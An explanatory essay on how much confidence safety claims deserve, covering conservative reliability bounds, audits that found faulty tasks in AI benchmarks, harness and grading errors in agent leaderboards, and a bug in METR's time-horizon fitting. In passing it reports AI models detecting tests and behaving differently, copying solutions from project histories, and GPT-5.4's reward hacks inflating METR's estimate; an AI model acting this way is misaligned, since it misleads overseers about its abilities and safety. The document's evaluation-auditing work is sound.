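Engineers face the same difficulty with the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor. The main protection system at Sizewell B, a British plant, was originally required to fail at most once in every 10,000 times it was needed. In the early 1990s experts could not agree that the evidence showed it met this requirement. A review of the whole plant found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a simpler backup system could be trusted further, and the regulators accepted that figure. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) asked when experts may settle for a weaker claim like this and treat it as certain.

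Suppose an expert has confidence 1 − x that a system's chance of failure is below y, so x is the expert's doubt. The expert says nothing else. In the worst case that fits this statement, the system fails with probability y if the expert is right and fails every time if the expert is wrong. The chance of failure is then at most

(1 − x) × y + x × 1 = x + y − xy.

This is the formula of Ord and colleagues with P(X|not A) set to 1, so nobody has to estimate that term. The result is severe. To support a claim of 1 in 1,000 with evidence for y = 1 in 10,000, the expert needs

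x = (0.001 − 0.0001) ÷ (1 − 0.0001) ≈ 0.0009,

or about 99.91% confidence. An expert who is 99% confident that the chance of failure is below 1 in 100,000 might think it safe to claim 1 in 1,000. The bound supports only about 1 in 100, because the 1% doubt outweighs everything else.

Bishop and colleagues call the bound too conservative to be useful on its own, but it improves quickly as the system passes tests. A system that always fails would fail the first test, so after a run of successes the worst case is a system that fails less often. They give the following values for an expert who starts with 99% confidence that the software fails at most 5 times in 10,000.

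| Tests without a failure | Upper bound on failures per 10,000 uses | Bound if the expert also sees a 50% chance of no faults at all |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 105 | 102 |
| 5 | 11.7 | 9.2 |
| 50 | 5.7 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 | 5.0 | 1.9 |

The middle column never falls below 5 because the expert has made no claim about lower failure rates, so the estimate cannot assume them. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) responds to the complaint that such methods are too pessimistic by arguing that the pessimism comes from how little the assessor knows and has observed.

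The tests must resemble real use and be independent of one another, and someone must recognise every failure. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that if an assessor doubts their independence, a very long run of successes can eventually reduce confidence, unless there is some chance that the software has no faults. AI evaluators have particular trouble making tests resemble real use, because a model that detects a test may behave differently in use. For a disaster like the destruction of the Earth, nobody can run tests that include a failure.

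Doubts also accumulate when a safety case needs many claims to be true at once. With 20 independent claims at 95% confidence each, multiplying gives 36% confidence overall. If the claims may not be independent, the cautious method is to add up the doubts, which gives 20 × 5% = 100% doubt and leaves no confidence. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies both methods to an argument that an AI model lacks dangerous hacking ability, and concludes that the confidence needed for each claim would be extremely difficult to reach. The same problem applies to AI risk reports that claim a very low risk.

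### Two lines of argument

Adding a step to an argument gives it another way to fail, but adding a separate argument for the same conclusion gives it a backup. Suppose the chemical company produces two arguments, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed. If the flaws are independent, the chance that both arguments fail is

0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001.

If both arguments fail, the risk of disaster is 1 in 1,000, so flaws now contribute only 1 in a billion. The overall risk is about 2 in a billion, compared with 1 in a million for a single argument.

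Giddings and Mangano's safety analysis of the LHC combined three arguments. The first was that any black holes the collider made would evaporate at once. The second was that black holes that did not evaporate would probably be unable to lose their electric charge, and charged black holes from cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth, so any harm they could do would already have happened. The third was that even stable, neutral black holes would either grow too slowly to matter or would have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see. Ord and colleagues found the combination much stronger than any one argument. But all three use theories of gravity, so a mistake in those theories could weaken more than one of them.

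A shared assumption cancels the benefit. If both of the chemical company's arguments use the same figure for the strength of a tank, and there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that this figure is badly wrong, the chance that both arguments fail is at least that high. The overall risk rises from about 2 in a billion to about 1 in 10 million. Improving other parts of either argument would hardly reduce the risk.

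A 1996 British defence standard recommended "two-legged" arguments for software, but Bishop and colleagues note that it gave no guidance on how much confidence the second leg adds. One leg might be a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, and the other a long series of tests. The proof and the tests catch different programming errors, but neither reveals a mistake in the specification if the testers use that same specification to judge the results.

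*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) shows that even a small chance of a failure shared by all reviewers limits how much confidence their agreement can give. Suppose ten reviewers each have a 20% chance of missing a flaw. If they work independently, all ten will miss it about once in 10 million times. But if there is a 1% chance that someone sent them all an outdated version of the model that lacks the flaw, they will all miss it at least 1% of the time, and adding ten more reviewers with the same file won't bring that below 1%. Unanimous approval can even suggest that something went wrong with the review, if reviewers usually raise a few mistaken objections to sound models.

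Anyone counting two arguments as independent should first list the data, software, theories and people they share. For example, a low score on a test of an AI model's hacking ability and an expert's reading of the test's transcripts both depend on the model having tried to succeed, so they are not fully independent.

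## Audits of the tasks in AI benchmarks

A low score on a hacking test is evidence of safety only if a model with the ability could have passed the test. Several large audits in 2026 found many tasks that a capable model would fail, and some that an incompetent one would pass. The audits examined benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, each with a reference answer or a test. A model's score is usually the share of tasks it passes, so in a set of 500, one faulty task changes the score by at most 0.2 percentage points, but 100 faulty tasks can change it by 20. The code that runs and logs the tests can add other errors.

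### Five ways a task can be wrong

A benchmark's reference answers can be wrong. In the tax tasks of the RuleArena benchmark, a model works through a tax form and states what the taxpayer owes. On one line, the model must subtract $8,192 from $7,102 and enter zero if the result is negative. The program that produced the reference answers did not change the negative result to zero and carried −$1,090 forward. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (Xiao and Cai, 2026) found that the reference answer was a refund of $387, although the taxpayer owed $703. The same omission affected 27 of 300 answers. This error lowers the score of a model that follows the form, and it can reward a model whose mistakes happen to lead to the same wrong answer.

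A task's instructions can be ambiguous. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, describe a question from BIXBench, a biology benchmark, that asked for an "average density" of certain DNA sites. Suppose one chromosome has 100 sites in 10 million DNA letters and another has 40 in 1 million. Averaging the two densities gives 25 per million, while dividing all the sites by the total length gives about 13. The benchmark accepts only one answer, so the ambiguity usually lowers scores, and by chance it lowers some models' scores more than others'.

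Benchmark tests can reject correct solutions. In one task from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of programming problems, a model must make a diagram tool read Python type hints. The hidden tests require a function named `get_annotation`, but the instructions never mention that name. A model that solves the problem with a differently named function fails the task, which lowers its score.

Some tests have the opposite fault and accept wrong work. In WorkArena++, a benchmark of office work, an agent has to schedule requests with no more than one hour between them. Xiao and Cai gave the checking program a schedule with a two-hour gap, and the program accepted the schedule because it allowed gaps of up to 24 hours. This fault raises scores, but the schedule was written for the experiment, so the result does not show how often real agents benefited.

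Finally, faults in a task's environment can lower or raise scores. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) lists two examples among the faults that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line work, set out to repair. One task depended on a live YouTube video, so every model would fail if the video disappeared. Another task had installation files left behind by mistake, which made cheating possible.

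The worst faults in a test of dangerous abilities are those that lower the score. When a high score instead means that an agent obeys its employer's rules, checks that accept wrong work are more dangerous.

### SWE-bench Verified and the 59.4% figure

Each SWE-bench task comes from a real request to fix or improve one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the request and the code as it was before a human programmer made the change. Its code must pass all of the task's tests, which it does not see. Because many of the original tasks were faulty, OpenAI asked experienced engineers to review 1,699 of them in 2024, with three engineers per task. The 500 that remained became SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* described as "verified to be non-problematic".

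OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second audit, of 138 of these 500 tasks. OpenAI chose the tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and another team checked every problem they reported. The auditors found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 49 of them, the tests required details such as a particular function name. In 26, the tests checked for things that were not in the instructions, and the other 7 had various faults.

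The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that at least 59.4% of the benchmark's tasks were flawed. That is a mistake, because OpenAI had looked only where o3 often failed. A task whose test rejects correct work makes models fail, so it is much more likely to be in that group than a sound task is. The audit directly supports a smaller figure for the whole benchmark:

82 ÷ 500 = 16.4%.

This is a minimum, since the audit did not cover the other 362 tasks. If 5% of those were also faulty, the total would be about 100 tasks, or 20%. The way OpenAI chose the sample also made the audit better at finding errors that lower scores than errors that raise them. A test that accepts wrong work makes a task easier to pass, so tasks with such tests are more likely to be among the 362 that o3 solved consistently.

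The 82 faulty tasks, 16.4% of the benchmark, were enough to make it useless for comparing the best models. If all of them were impossible, no model could score above 83.6%, and the record was already 80.9%. Yet GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a setting called `edit_only` that the instructions did not clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had memorized the setting from the project's release notes. So a faulty test can measure memorization instead of programming ability, and a newer model may score higher only because its training data included more of the answers.

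### SWE-bench Pro and four estimates of one error rate

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark built by Scale AI. It retracted that advice on 8 July 2026, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit that led to the retraction. An automatic filter checked the instructions, tests and models' attempts for all 731 public tasks and flagged 286, which then went through two reviews. In the first, AI agents ran tests and searched the code, and a researcher made the final decision. In the second, five engineers judged each task before seeing the filter's analysis. The first review found 200 broken tasks and the second found 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the public tasks were broken.

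This percentage, unlike the 59.4%, is a share of the whole benchmark. But the engineers reviewed only flagged tasks, so it leaves out any fault that the filter missed. They may also have judged the tasks more harshly because every one was already under suspicion. OpenAI could have tested for both problems by mixing in some unflagged tasks without telling the engineers which they were. For example, if the engineers had found faults in 5 of 50 unflagged tasks picked at random, about 44 of the 445 tasks that the filter passed would probably have been faulty.

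Others have estimated the error rate for the same 731 tasks. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes one person's audit of the full set. The benchmark's maintainers did not respond to the findings. Wang and colleagues had an AI model inspect every task without seeing any attempted solutions.

| Audit | What counted as faulty | Share of the 731 tasks |
|---|---|---|
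| Wang and colleagues, AI model alone | Serious faults visible in the task files | 12% |
| *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* | Tasks that cannot be solved as written | 15–24% |
| OpenAI, AI agents and a researcher | Broken tasks among those flagged | 27% |
| OpenAI, five engineers per task | Broken tasks among those flagged | 34% |

Much of the spread between the audits probably comes from how they defined a faulty task. The LessWrong audit counted tasks that models cannot solve, while OpenAI also counted tasks whose tests are too weak to catch an incomplete solution. Engineers identified weak tests as the main fault in about 69 tasks, but the AI-assisted review did so in only about 30. An auditor that overlooks weak tests will make a benchmark look stricter than it is.

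Models pass some of the broken tasks. If all 200 tasks in the lower of OpenAI's two counts were impossible, no model could score above 73%, but the best model had reached 80.3%. The extra passes must have come from weak tests, lucky guesses, memory or cheating. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* mentions that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

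### FrontierMath

FrontierMath consists of very hard, mostly unpublished mathematics problems that expert mathematicians wrote and checked. Its publisher, the research institute Epoch AI, reviewed the whole benchmark in 2026 with OpenAI's support. In May, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed most of the flags were right but waited for a human review before publishing new scores. In June, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reported the final figure, errors in 42% of problems. This is higher than the May figure either because the human reviewers found more errors or because it includes non-fatal errors.

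According to the reference site systems-analysis.ru, Epoch corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, so 147 (42%) were faulty. This rate is for the whole set, unlike the 59.4% for SWE-bench Verified.

The news aggregator Backlist reports in *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* that the corrections raised scores but left the rankings broadly similar. Large errors can leave a ranking intact if they affect every model alike, so a stable ranking is little reassurance when a safety decision depends on the score itself. Suppose model A can solve 60% of the problems and model B 40%, and a random 30% of the reference answers are false. A then scores 42% and B 28%, so A is still ahead. But a developer that had promised extra safeguards at a score of 50% would wrongly conclude that neither model had reached that level.

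### AI models as auditors

Tu and colleagues built BenchGuard, a program that gives a language model a task's instruction, reference solution, scoring program and environment description together. The model looks for contradictions between them and cites the lines that conflict. In one task of ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis problems, the instruction named one file of heart recordings while the reference solution used another. A second task asked for chemical formulas, but the scoring program checked for drug names. Each part seems reasonable when read separately, which may be why several rounds of human review missed both faults. The benchmark's creators confirmed these two faults and ten others that BenchGuard had found.

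Those 12 confirmed faults show that the method finds real errors, but not how many it misses, because BenchGuard itself supplied the list. BIXBench gives a better test of that, because experts had independently reviewed 50 of its tasks and corrected 24 faults. The best of five language models found 13 of the 24, and together the five found 20. They would have found about 23 if they had missed faults independently, so they tended to miss the same ones, as Panko's students did.

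The five models also produced many false alarms. They reported 383 problems, often reporting the same one several times. Of these, 111 matched the experts' corrections at least in part. Tu and colleagues sorted the other 272. About 200 were complaints about harmless scoring details, defensible scientific choices or information that the environment already supplied, and another 44 asked for clarifications that would not change the score. The last 24 were reports of five probable errors that the experts had overlooked. In one, the reference solution silently dropped two samples from the data, and all five models noticed. The false alarms were a minor drawback, since sorting the reports took less than an hour and the whole audit cost less than $15.

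Wang and colleagues applied a similar method to 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. Their auditor, Claude Opus 4.7, was told to imagine giving each task's instruction to five experienced developers. A task counted as faulty if most of them could not reliably produce a solution that the test would accept. Tasks that were clear but difficult did not count as faulty. The auditor found serious faults in 25.7% of tasks and minor ones in another 15.1%. The audit cost about $0.60 per task, or $200 to $400 for a benchmark of 500 tasks.

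The team reviewed 56 of the auditor's serious findings by hand. They fully confirmed 73%, and 91% were at least partly correct. To estimate how many faults the auditor misses, they tested an earlier version of the same AI model on Terminal-Bench 2, whose maintainers had independently published repairs for 21 faults. This version, which could also read records of attempts, found 14 of them. A rough correction for false alarms lowers the 25.7% estimate to about 19%, and allowing for the missed third then raises it to about 28%. The original estimate is therefore plausible for the kinds of benchmark on which the team checked it.

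The auditor reported serious faults in 42.2% of tasks about safety and alignment, the highest rate of any field, compared with 13.2% in mathematics. But the hand review included no safety benchmarks, only 12 benchmarks in subjects such as coding, mathematics and office work. Some of the safety results look suspicious. The auditor flagged 197 of 200 tasks in one benchmark and 115 of 116 in another, which suggests either one fault repeated throughout the set or one misunderstanding by the auditor. Without the three most heavily flagged of the larger safety benchmarks, the rate would still be about one third. That is high enough to justify having people check these benchmarks, but the 42.2% figure is not very reliable.

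### Recalculating the scores

Wang and colleagues recalculated the SWE-bench Verified rankings twice, using the AI auditor's findings from records of attempts. The first time, they removed every task with a serious or minor fault. The second time, they removed only the tasks with serious faults. The table gives each system's score, with its rank in brackets.

| System | All 500 tasks | Without any flagged task | Without seriously faulty tasks |
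|---|---|---|---|
| Sonar with Claude 4.5 Opus | 79.2% (1st) | 90.8% (1st) | 84.1% (1st) |
| EPAM with Claude 4 Sonnet | 76.8% (5th) | 87.5% (13th) | 81.3% (7th) |
| Warp | 75.6% (11th) | 88.3% (4th) | 79.7% (15th) |
| Sonar with Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 74.8% (15th) | 88.0% (7th) | 80.0% (14th) |

Warp rose to 4th place under one rule and fell to 15th under the other, although its answers had not changed. The top three systems kept their places under both rules. Many of the systems below them were only a few points apart, so removing a few tasks was enough to change their order.

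Xiao and Cai instead corrected the answers or the scoring and kept all the tasks. They audited nine benchmarks that test whether models apply written rules, such as tax law, and supported each finding with a specific case, a passage of the rules or a program run. They used AI models to help with reading and did not use subject experts. They rejected at least one suspected error as a false alarm. They chose which cases to examine, so the audit gives no general error rate.

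In the tax section of LegalBench, the scoring program deleted decimal points, so it read an answer of $259,487.13 as nearly $26 million. It also rejected every correct answer of zero. Correcting both errors raised the scores of three AI models from 8 or 9 accepted answers out of 96 to between 87 and 91, and changed their ranking. Correcting RuleArena's false tax answers had a smaller effect. The same models gained between 15 and 25 accepted answers out of 300, and their ranking stayed the same.

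Corrections can also lower a score. ScienceAgentBench released a repaired version after BenchGuard's audit, and most of the published results rose by up to two points, but one fell from 43.1% to 41.2%. If a correction raises every score, auditors should ask whether they searched as hard for tests that accept wrong work as for tests that reject correct work.

### EVMBench

Faults in a security benchmark can distort estimates of how dangerous a model is. OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm released EVMBench in February 2026 to measure how well AI agents find, repair and exploit weaknesses in smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that often control money. It contains 120 weaknesses, mostly from public audits. OpenZeppelin (2026), a company that audits such contracts, reviewed part of the set and concluded that at least four weaknesses labelled high severity could not be exploited.

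One supposed attack, cancelling the same order twice to collect two refunds, fails because the first cancellation erases the name of the order's owner, and the program can't cancel an order without an owner. Another relied on a subtraction going below zero and wrapping round to a huge number. Older versions of the programming language allowed this, but the version in this contract stops the transaction.

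When the task is to find weaknesses, a false entry raises the score of an agent that repeats the mistaken report and lowers the score of an agent that reads the code correctly. When the task is to carry out the attack, a false entry makes it impossible, so the model looks less dangerous than it is. OpenZeppelin also pointed out that many of the original audit reports were public before the leading models' training cutoffs, so a model may remember a weakness instead of discovering it and look more dangerous than it is.

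OpenZeppelin had a commercial reason to find fault, because it sells security audits, and in the same article it recommended that experienced security researchers review such benchmarks and announced AI security work of its own. But anyone with the code can check its four main claims by trying the attacks. The choice of sample matters more. The company reviewed only contracts audited after August 2025, to limit the effect of memory, and didn't say how many weaknesses it had checked. Four out of 120, or about 3%, is therefore a minimum, and the true rate could be much higher.

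### When removing faulty tasks biases the ranking

Auditors who look for faults mainly where models fail can bias a ranking even if every fault they find is real. Suppose a benchmark has 80 sound tasks and 20 faulty ones, and models A and B each pass 50 of the sound tasks. On the faulty tasks, chance decides. A passes ten and B passes the other ten, so both score 60%. An auditor who works for A's developer checks only the tasks that A failed, finds ten faulty ones and removes them. Ninety tasks remain, of which A passes 60 and B only 50:

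A: 60 ÷ 90 = 67%

B: 50 ÷ 90 = 56%

Without any of the 20 faulty tasks, both would score 62.5%. The one-sided search has turned a tie into a lead of 11 points.

OpenAI chose which SWE-bench Verified tasks to audit based on its own model's failures. This would have been a serious problem if it had published a new ranking from the remaining tasks, but it stopped using the benchmark instead. The Decoder noted that OpenAI might also have had a strategic reason to stop, since a benchmark whose answers have leaked can make rivals look better.

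Wang and colleagues also tested whether an auditor who reads records of attempts labels tasks as faulty just because the agents failed them. The auditor also flagged many tasks that the agents had passed, and on most benchmarks it flagged at least as large a share of these as it did without the records. This is good evidence that failure alone did not produce the flags. The auditor may still have a weaker bias towards flagging difficult tasks, which are easy to mistake for unclear ones. Removing difficult tasks raises scores even if nothing is wrong with them, so the higher scores after filtering do not prove that the removed tasks were faulty.

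An auditor can avoid much of this bias by working without any results, but will then miss faults that appear only when a task runs. In the study by Wang and colleagues, the version without records recognised on average only about half of the serious faults that the version with records had found. A reasonable compromise is to show the auditor attempts from several developers' models, including both passes and failures, and to fix the rules for removal before calculating any scores. Checking a random sample of unflagged tasks then shows how much the audit missed.

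Repairing a task is better than removing it, because removal changes what the benchmark covers. If only the reference answer or the scoring was wrong, it is enough to rescore the models' stored answers. If the instruction or a hint is corrected, the models have to be run again, because their stored answers were given to the old version. When Xiao and Cai gave Haiku 5.5 the benchmark's own intermediate results in an adapted legal task, it answered 50 of 69 questions correctly. With corrected intermediate results, it answered 68 correctly. Rescoring the first set of answers would not have shown this improvement. Xiao and Cai recommend that auditors keep each version separate and, if they exclude tasks, report the number of tasks before and after.

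Developers often have to make safety decisions before these repairs are finished, but evaluators can calculate how much the faults could matter. Suppose a model passes 40 of 100 hacking tasks, and 15 of its 60 failures are on tasks with faults that could have blocked a correct solution. If all 100 tasks worked properly, the model would score between 40% and 55%, provided that the 40 passes are genuine. If the developer's limit is 60%, the faults do not affect the decision. If the limit is 50%, the developer should treat the model as having reached it until someone repairs and reruns those 15 tasks.

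## Recomputing published AI results from stored records

A benchmark's published score can be wrong even when every task is sound. The harness has to detect when an agent has finished, call the grader, log costs and store results, and analysts then combine hundreds of passes and failures into a single number. Mistakes at these stages often take less work to correct than a faulty task, because anyone with the right records can recompute the result.

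Liu audited two public rankings of AI agents in this way. One was the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which runs many agents through one shared harness and publishes full records of what they did. The other was the ranking for τ²-bench ("tau squared bench"), a test of customer-service agents. Liu found four silent errors without running any agents.

### Costs counted twice

HAL publishes the cost of each run next to its accuracy so readers can see which agents are worth their price. An agent's request to a language model passes through a wrapper program and then through the model provider's own software. HAL's logging tool recorded both stages, one entry nested inside the other, with the same answer and the same number of tokens. The program that calculated costs added up every entry, so it counted the cost of many requests twice.

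Liu added up only the outer entries and compared the totals. Of the 134 runs with logs, 70 had exactly double the correct number of tokens and 46 had the correct number. HAL listed one run with Claude Opus 4.1 at $149.98, although it had cost $74.99, and either price is believable for fifty tasks.

Whether a cost was doubled depended on the agent program and the model's provider, so the error could change how the agents ranked by cost. Suppose agent A costs $60 and agent B costs $80. If only A's requests have double entries, the table shows $120 for A and $80 for B, so A looks more expensive. HAL's team had removed such duplicates from the transcripts it prepared for its own study, but the cost program still counted them.

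### An agent that often went ungraded

In TAU-bench Airline, one of HAL's benchmarks, an agent changes flight reservations for a simulated customer. The grader compares the airline's database at the end of the conversation with the one that the correct actions would have produced. HAL ran nine language models in two agent programs: Tool-Calling, which was specific to this benchmark, and the Generalist, which was meant for any kind of task. On the 41 tasks that involve the database, the Generalist scored 13 percentage points lower than Tool-Calling. A reader might have concluded that general-purpose agents are poor at customer service.

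The gap came from how the Generalist ended its conversations. The grader runs only if the agent hands the customer over to a human or the simulated customer replies with a stop signal. The Generalist sends a closing message and exits. The simulated customer usually doesn't answer that message with the stop signal, so the grader never runs and the harness stores a zero, the same score as a failure. The grader ran on 98% of Tool-Calling's task attempts but only 51% of the Generalist's.

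Liu graded the remaining episodes by repeating the agent's stored actions in the same version of the airline program and applying the benchmark's own rule. The Generalist's accuracy rose from 0.30 to 0.43, while Tool-Calling's barely changed, leaving the two agents tied. The size of the gain depended on the language model.

| Language model | Tool-Calling, regraded | Generalist, as published | Generalist, all episodes graded |
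|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 44% | 34% | 43% |
| o3 | 49% | 20% | 38% |
| o4-mini | 41% | 18% | 38% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 22% | 20% | 32% |

The Generalist still trails with seven of the nine models, compared with eight before. Each of its figures is based on only 40 to 82 episodes, so differences of a few points mean little.

Leaving out the ungraded episodes would also have been a mistake. About half of the episodes reached the grader, and all the passes came from that half, so accuracy on those episodes alone would have been close to 0.6, well above 0.43. The two halves differ in difficulty or in how the agent handled them, and measuring that difference requires grading the missing half.

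The figure of 0.43 probably overstates how much useful work the Generalist did, because most of the gain comes from tasks in which the correct actions only look something up. An agent passes these tasks if it leaves the database unchanged, even if it does nothing. Tool-Calling is scored the same way, so the comparison is still fair. On tasks that require a change to the database, the Generalist's accuracy rose only from 0.28 to 0.33. That gain is genuine, because all 23 of the newly passed episodes contain the required change.

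Liu also tested the regrading method on episodes that already had grades in HAL. Rerunning the grader at the recorded end of each conversation reproduced the stored result in all 1,951 cases. Repeating only the agent's own actions reproduced 97% of Tool-Calling's results and 84% of the Generalist's. Nearly all the Generalist's mismatches were passes that became failures, so the method is more likely to underrate the Generalist than to overrate it.

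In a dangerous-capability test, the same fault would make a model look safer than it is.

### The grader's actions in the agent's record

The airline program keeps a list of every action taken in it. To work out the correct final database, the grader resets the data and carries out the reference actions in the same program, which adds them to the same list. HAL stored the whole list as the agent's actions. Liu compared the lists with the agents' own tool calls in the raw logs and found the grader's actions in 68% of 2,334 records. In 58 records, the list showed the complete reference solution even though the agent had used no tools.

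Anyone who counts an agent's actions in these records, or trains a new model on them, is also including some of the grader's actions. These aren't always at the end of the list, so cutting off the end doesn't reliably remove them. When the Generalist handed a customer over to a human, the grader ran at once and HAL's harness added the closing message afterwards, which left the grader's actions in the middle. Liu's first version of the audit assumed that they were always at the end, so it missed 73 episodes in which the grader had run. Liu published a correction in November.

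### Regrading with newer software

Benchmark developers improve their grading programs. τ²-bench has a command that regrades old conversations with the new program, so that old and new scores stay comparable. Liu ran this command on public files with several versions of the software.

For the banking tasks, the developers had announced a correction and warned that scores from before and after it were not comparable. Regrading reversed 4 of the 136 pairwise comparisons among 17 submissions and moved Gemini 3 Flash from ninth place to a tie for fifth. The correction was right, so the old ranking is wrong wherever it was quoted.

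The developers had changed the pass criteria for 14 of the 50 airline tasks and listed the changes without such a warning. In four older files, 77 of 800 results flipped, some from pass to fail and others from fail to pass. The files' scores changed by between −7 and +2.5 points, and two models swapped ranks.

The command failed badly on four telecom files. In telecom tasks, some of the tools belong to the customer, and replaying a file from "solo mode" requires those tools as well. The command identifies solo-mode files by checking for one agent name, but these four files used a slightly different one. The command therefore rebuilt the telecom system without the customer's tools, and every stored action that used one returned "not found". An earlier version might have stopped there, but the developers had made the command more lenient so that it could still grade old files. It printed a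 warning for each missing tool, carried on and reported a score.

The four scores fell by 59 to 82 points, one of them from 0.99 to 0.17. Another file from the same mode, with the name that the command recognises, kept its original score. This is good evidence that the name check caused the fall. It also suggests an easy test for any new grader, which is to run it first on old files whose scores should not change.

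### Notes beside unchanged numbers

Liu reported the three HAL errors to the maintainers on 3 September 2026. By Liu's account, one of them replied on 7 October that the team had reproduced all three in its own archive and added notes to the website. According to the notes, some costs are too high by varying amounts, readers should not compare the Generalist's airline scores directly with Tool-Calling's because they are a lower bound, and users should remove the reference actions before studying an agent's behaviour. On 3 November the costs, scores and stored action lists were unchanged. The developers of τ²-bench had not replied, and a volunteer's repair of the name check was waiting for their approval.

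The team responded quickly, in five weeks, and its notes are frank. It had confirmed the errors and warned users, but it had not recalculated the published results, so a reader who sorts HAL's table by cost still gets the wrong order. Someone who downloaded the records in August will not see a note on a website. One reason to keep the old numbers is that other researchers have quoted them and need to be able to find them. A second column with corrected values would fix the table without removing them. Liu also proposes putting a list of known errors inside the data archive, so that every new copy includes it.

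### METR's flattened curve

METR's time horizons depend on a further stage of calculation, in which a program fits a curve to an AI model's passes and failures. METR described the program, and a mistake in it, in a post on its modelling assumptions. There are about 230 tasks, each with the time that a skilled human needs, and a model attempts each one several times. The curve is

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β).

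- t is the length of the task in human time.
- h is the 50% time horizon. When t equals h, the formula gives 1 ÷ 2.
- β is the slope. The larger it is, the faster the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

The program was supposed to find the h and β that make the observed results most probable. It measures fit with the log-likelihood, L, which is higher when the fit is better. For each task, it multiplies the observed success rate by the logarithm of the predicted chance of success, does the same for failure, and adds the two. L is the sum of these values over all tasks, with less weight for each task that belongs to a large family of similar ones.

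Until 3 March 2026 the program instead looked for the highest value of

10 × L − β².

The β² term penalizes steep slopes, which is called regularization. The penalty is 0.36 points for a slope of 0.6 but only 0.25 for a slope of 0.5, so the program fitted a flatter curve than the results supported. Such penalties can stabilize a fit when data are scarce, but this one pulled the slope towards zero. A slope of zero would implausibly mean that a model solves half of all tasks, whatever their length.

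The slope matters most for the 80% horizon, the length of task that a model should complete four times out of five:

80% horizon = h × (1 ÷ 4)^(1 ÷ β).

For a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, a slope of 0.6 gives 12 × 0.099 = 1.19 hours. A slope of 0.5 gives 12 × 0.0625 = 0.75 hours, which is 37% less.

This calculation holds the 50% horizon fixed, but in a real fit it moves as well. Most of METR's tasks are shorter than a strong model's 50% horizon, so the curve has to match the results on those tasks and then extend into a range with little data. Suppose a model passes 70% of three-hour tasks. A curve through that point with a slope of 0.6 falls to 50% at 12.3 hours. With a slope of 0.55, it reaches 50% at 14 hours, while the 80% horizon shrinks from 73 minutes to 68. For a weak model, most tasks are longer than the 50% horizon. A flatter curve through its low success rates rises more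 slowly towards the short tasks, so it reaches 50% at a shorter length.

The penalty therefore raised the 50% horizons of strong models and tended to lower those of weak ones, which made progress look somewhat faster than it was. METR corrected the program by replacing the 10 with 100,000, so that the penalty no longer has any practical effect, and refitted the curves to the stored results. Recent models' 50% horizons fell by up to 20%. A published horizon of 15 hours, for example, could have fallen to 12.

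METR recorded the correction in the update log of *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page with its current results, and mentioned it in its *Progress Report* (2026). Neither these nor the post on modelling assumptions explains who found the mistake or how. METR publishes its analysis program and data, so an outsider could have found it too. Running the AI models again would not have helped, because the new results would have gone through the same faulty fit.

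The mistake was small compared with the uncertainty in the estimates. When METR (2026) introduced its current task set, its upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times the estimate. In a note on the method's limits, METR (2026) put the usual error at about a factor of two in each direction, and its author could not tell whether a Claude model's true horizon was 3.5 hours or 6.5. Several decisions that METR could reasonably have made differently also affect the estimates at least as much as the mistake did.

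| Change to the calculation | Effect on recent models' 50% horizons |
|---|---|
| Removing the penalty (the correction) | Down by up to 20% |
| Using another reasonable curve | Down by up to 35% |
| Leaving out tasks that are public | Down by 40% for Claude Opus 4.6, usually within 5–10% for others |
| Counting every task over 8 hours as 8 hours | Down by 10–15% |
| Allowing for errors in the human times | Down by perhaps 30%, but anything from 0 to 60% is possible |

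Better results can produce a shorter 50% horizon, as one of METR's experiments shows. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes failed tasks that take a human less than 15 minutes. When METR changed all those failures to successes, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A few failures on very easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, and a flatter curve falls to 50% only at longer task lengths. Without those failures, the program could fit a steeper curve, and the 80% horizon almost doubled.

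The correction in the table fixes a bug, even if the effect is small, because the program did a different calculation from the one METR had said it was doing. The other rows reflect choices between defensible methods, and METR can only report how much those choices matter. Most of them lower the 50% horizon and several raise the 80% horizon, so a developer that sets a limit on the 80% horizon should worry more about an estimate that is too low.

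### Successes that came from cheating

METR's review of GPT-5.4 changed the estimate far more than the bug did. When METR stopped counting reward hacks as successes, the estimate fell from roughly 13 hours to about 6. According to an AI-generated news item by Smith, the lower figure was about 5.7 hours, and METR had counted the hacks as failures, which is its standard practice. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to find suspicious runs. Several people then review the flagged runs and decide the scores, and the program refits the curve.

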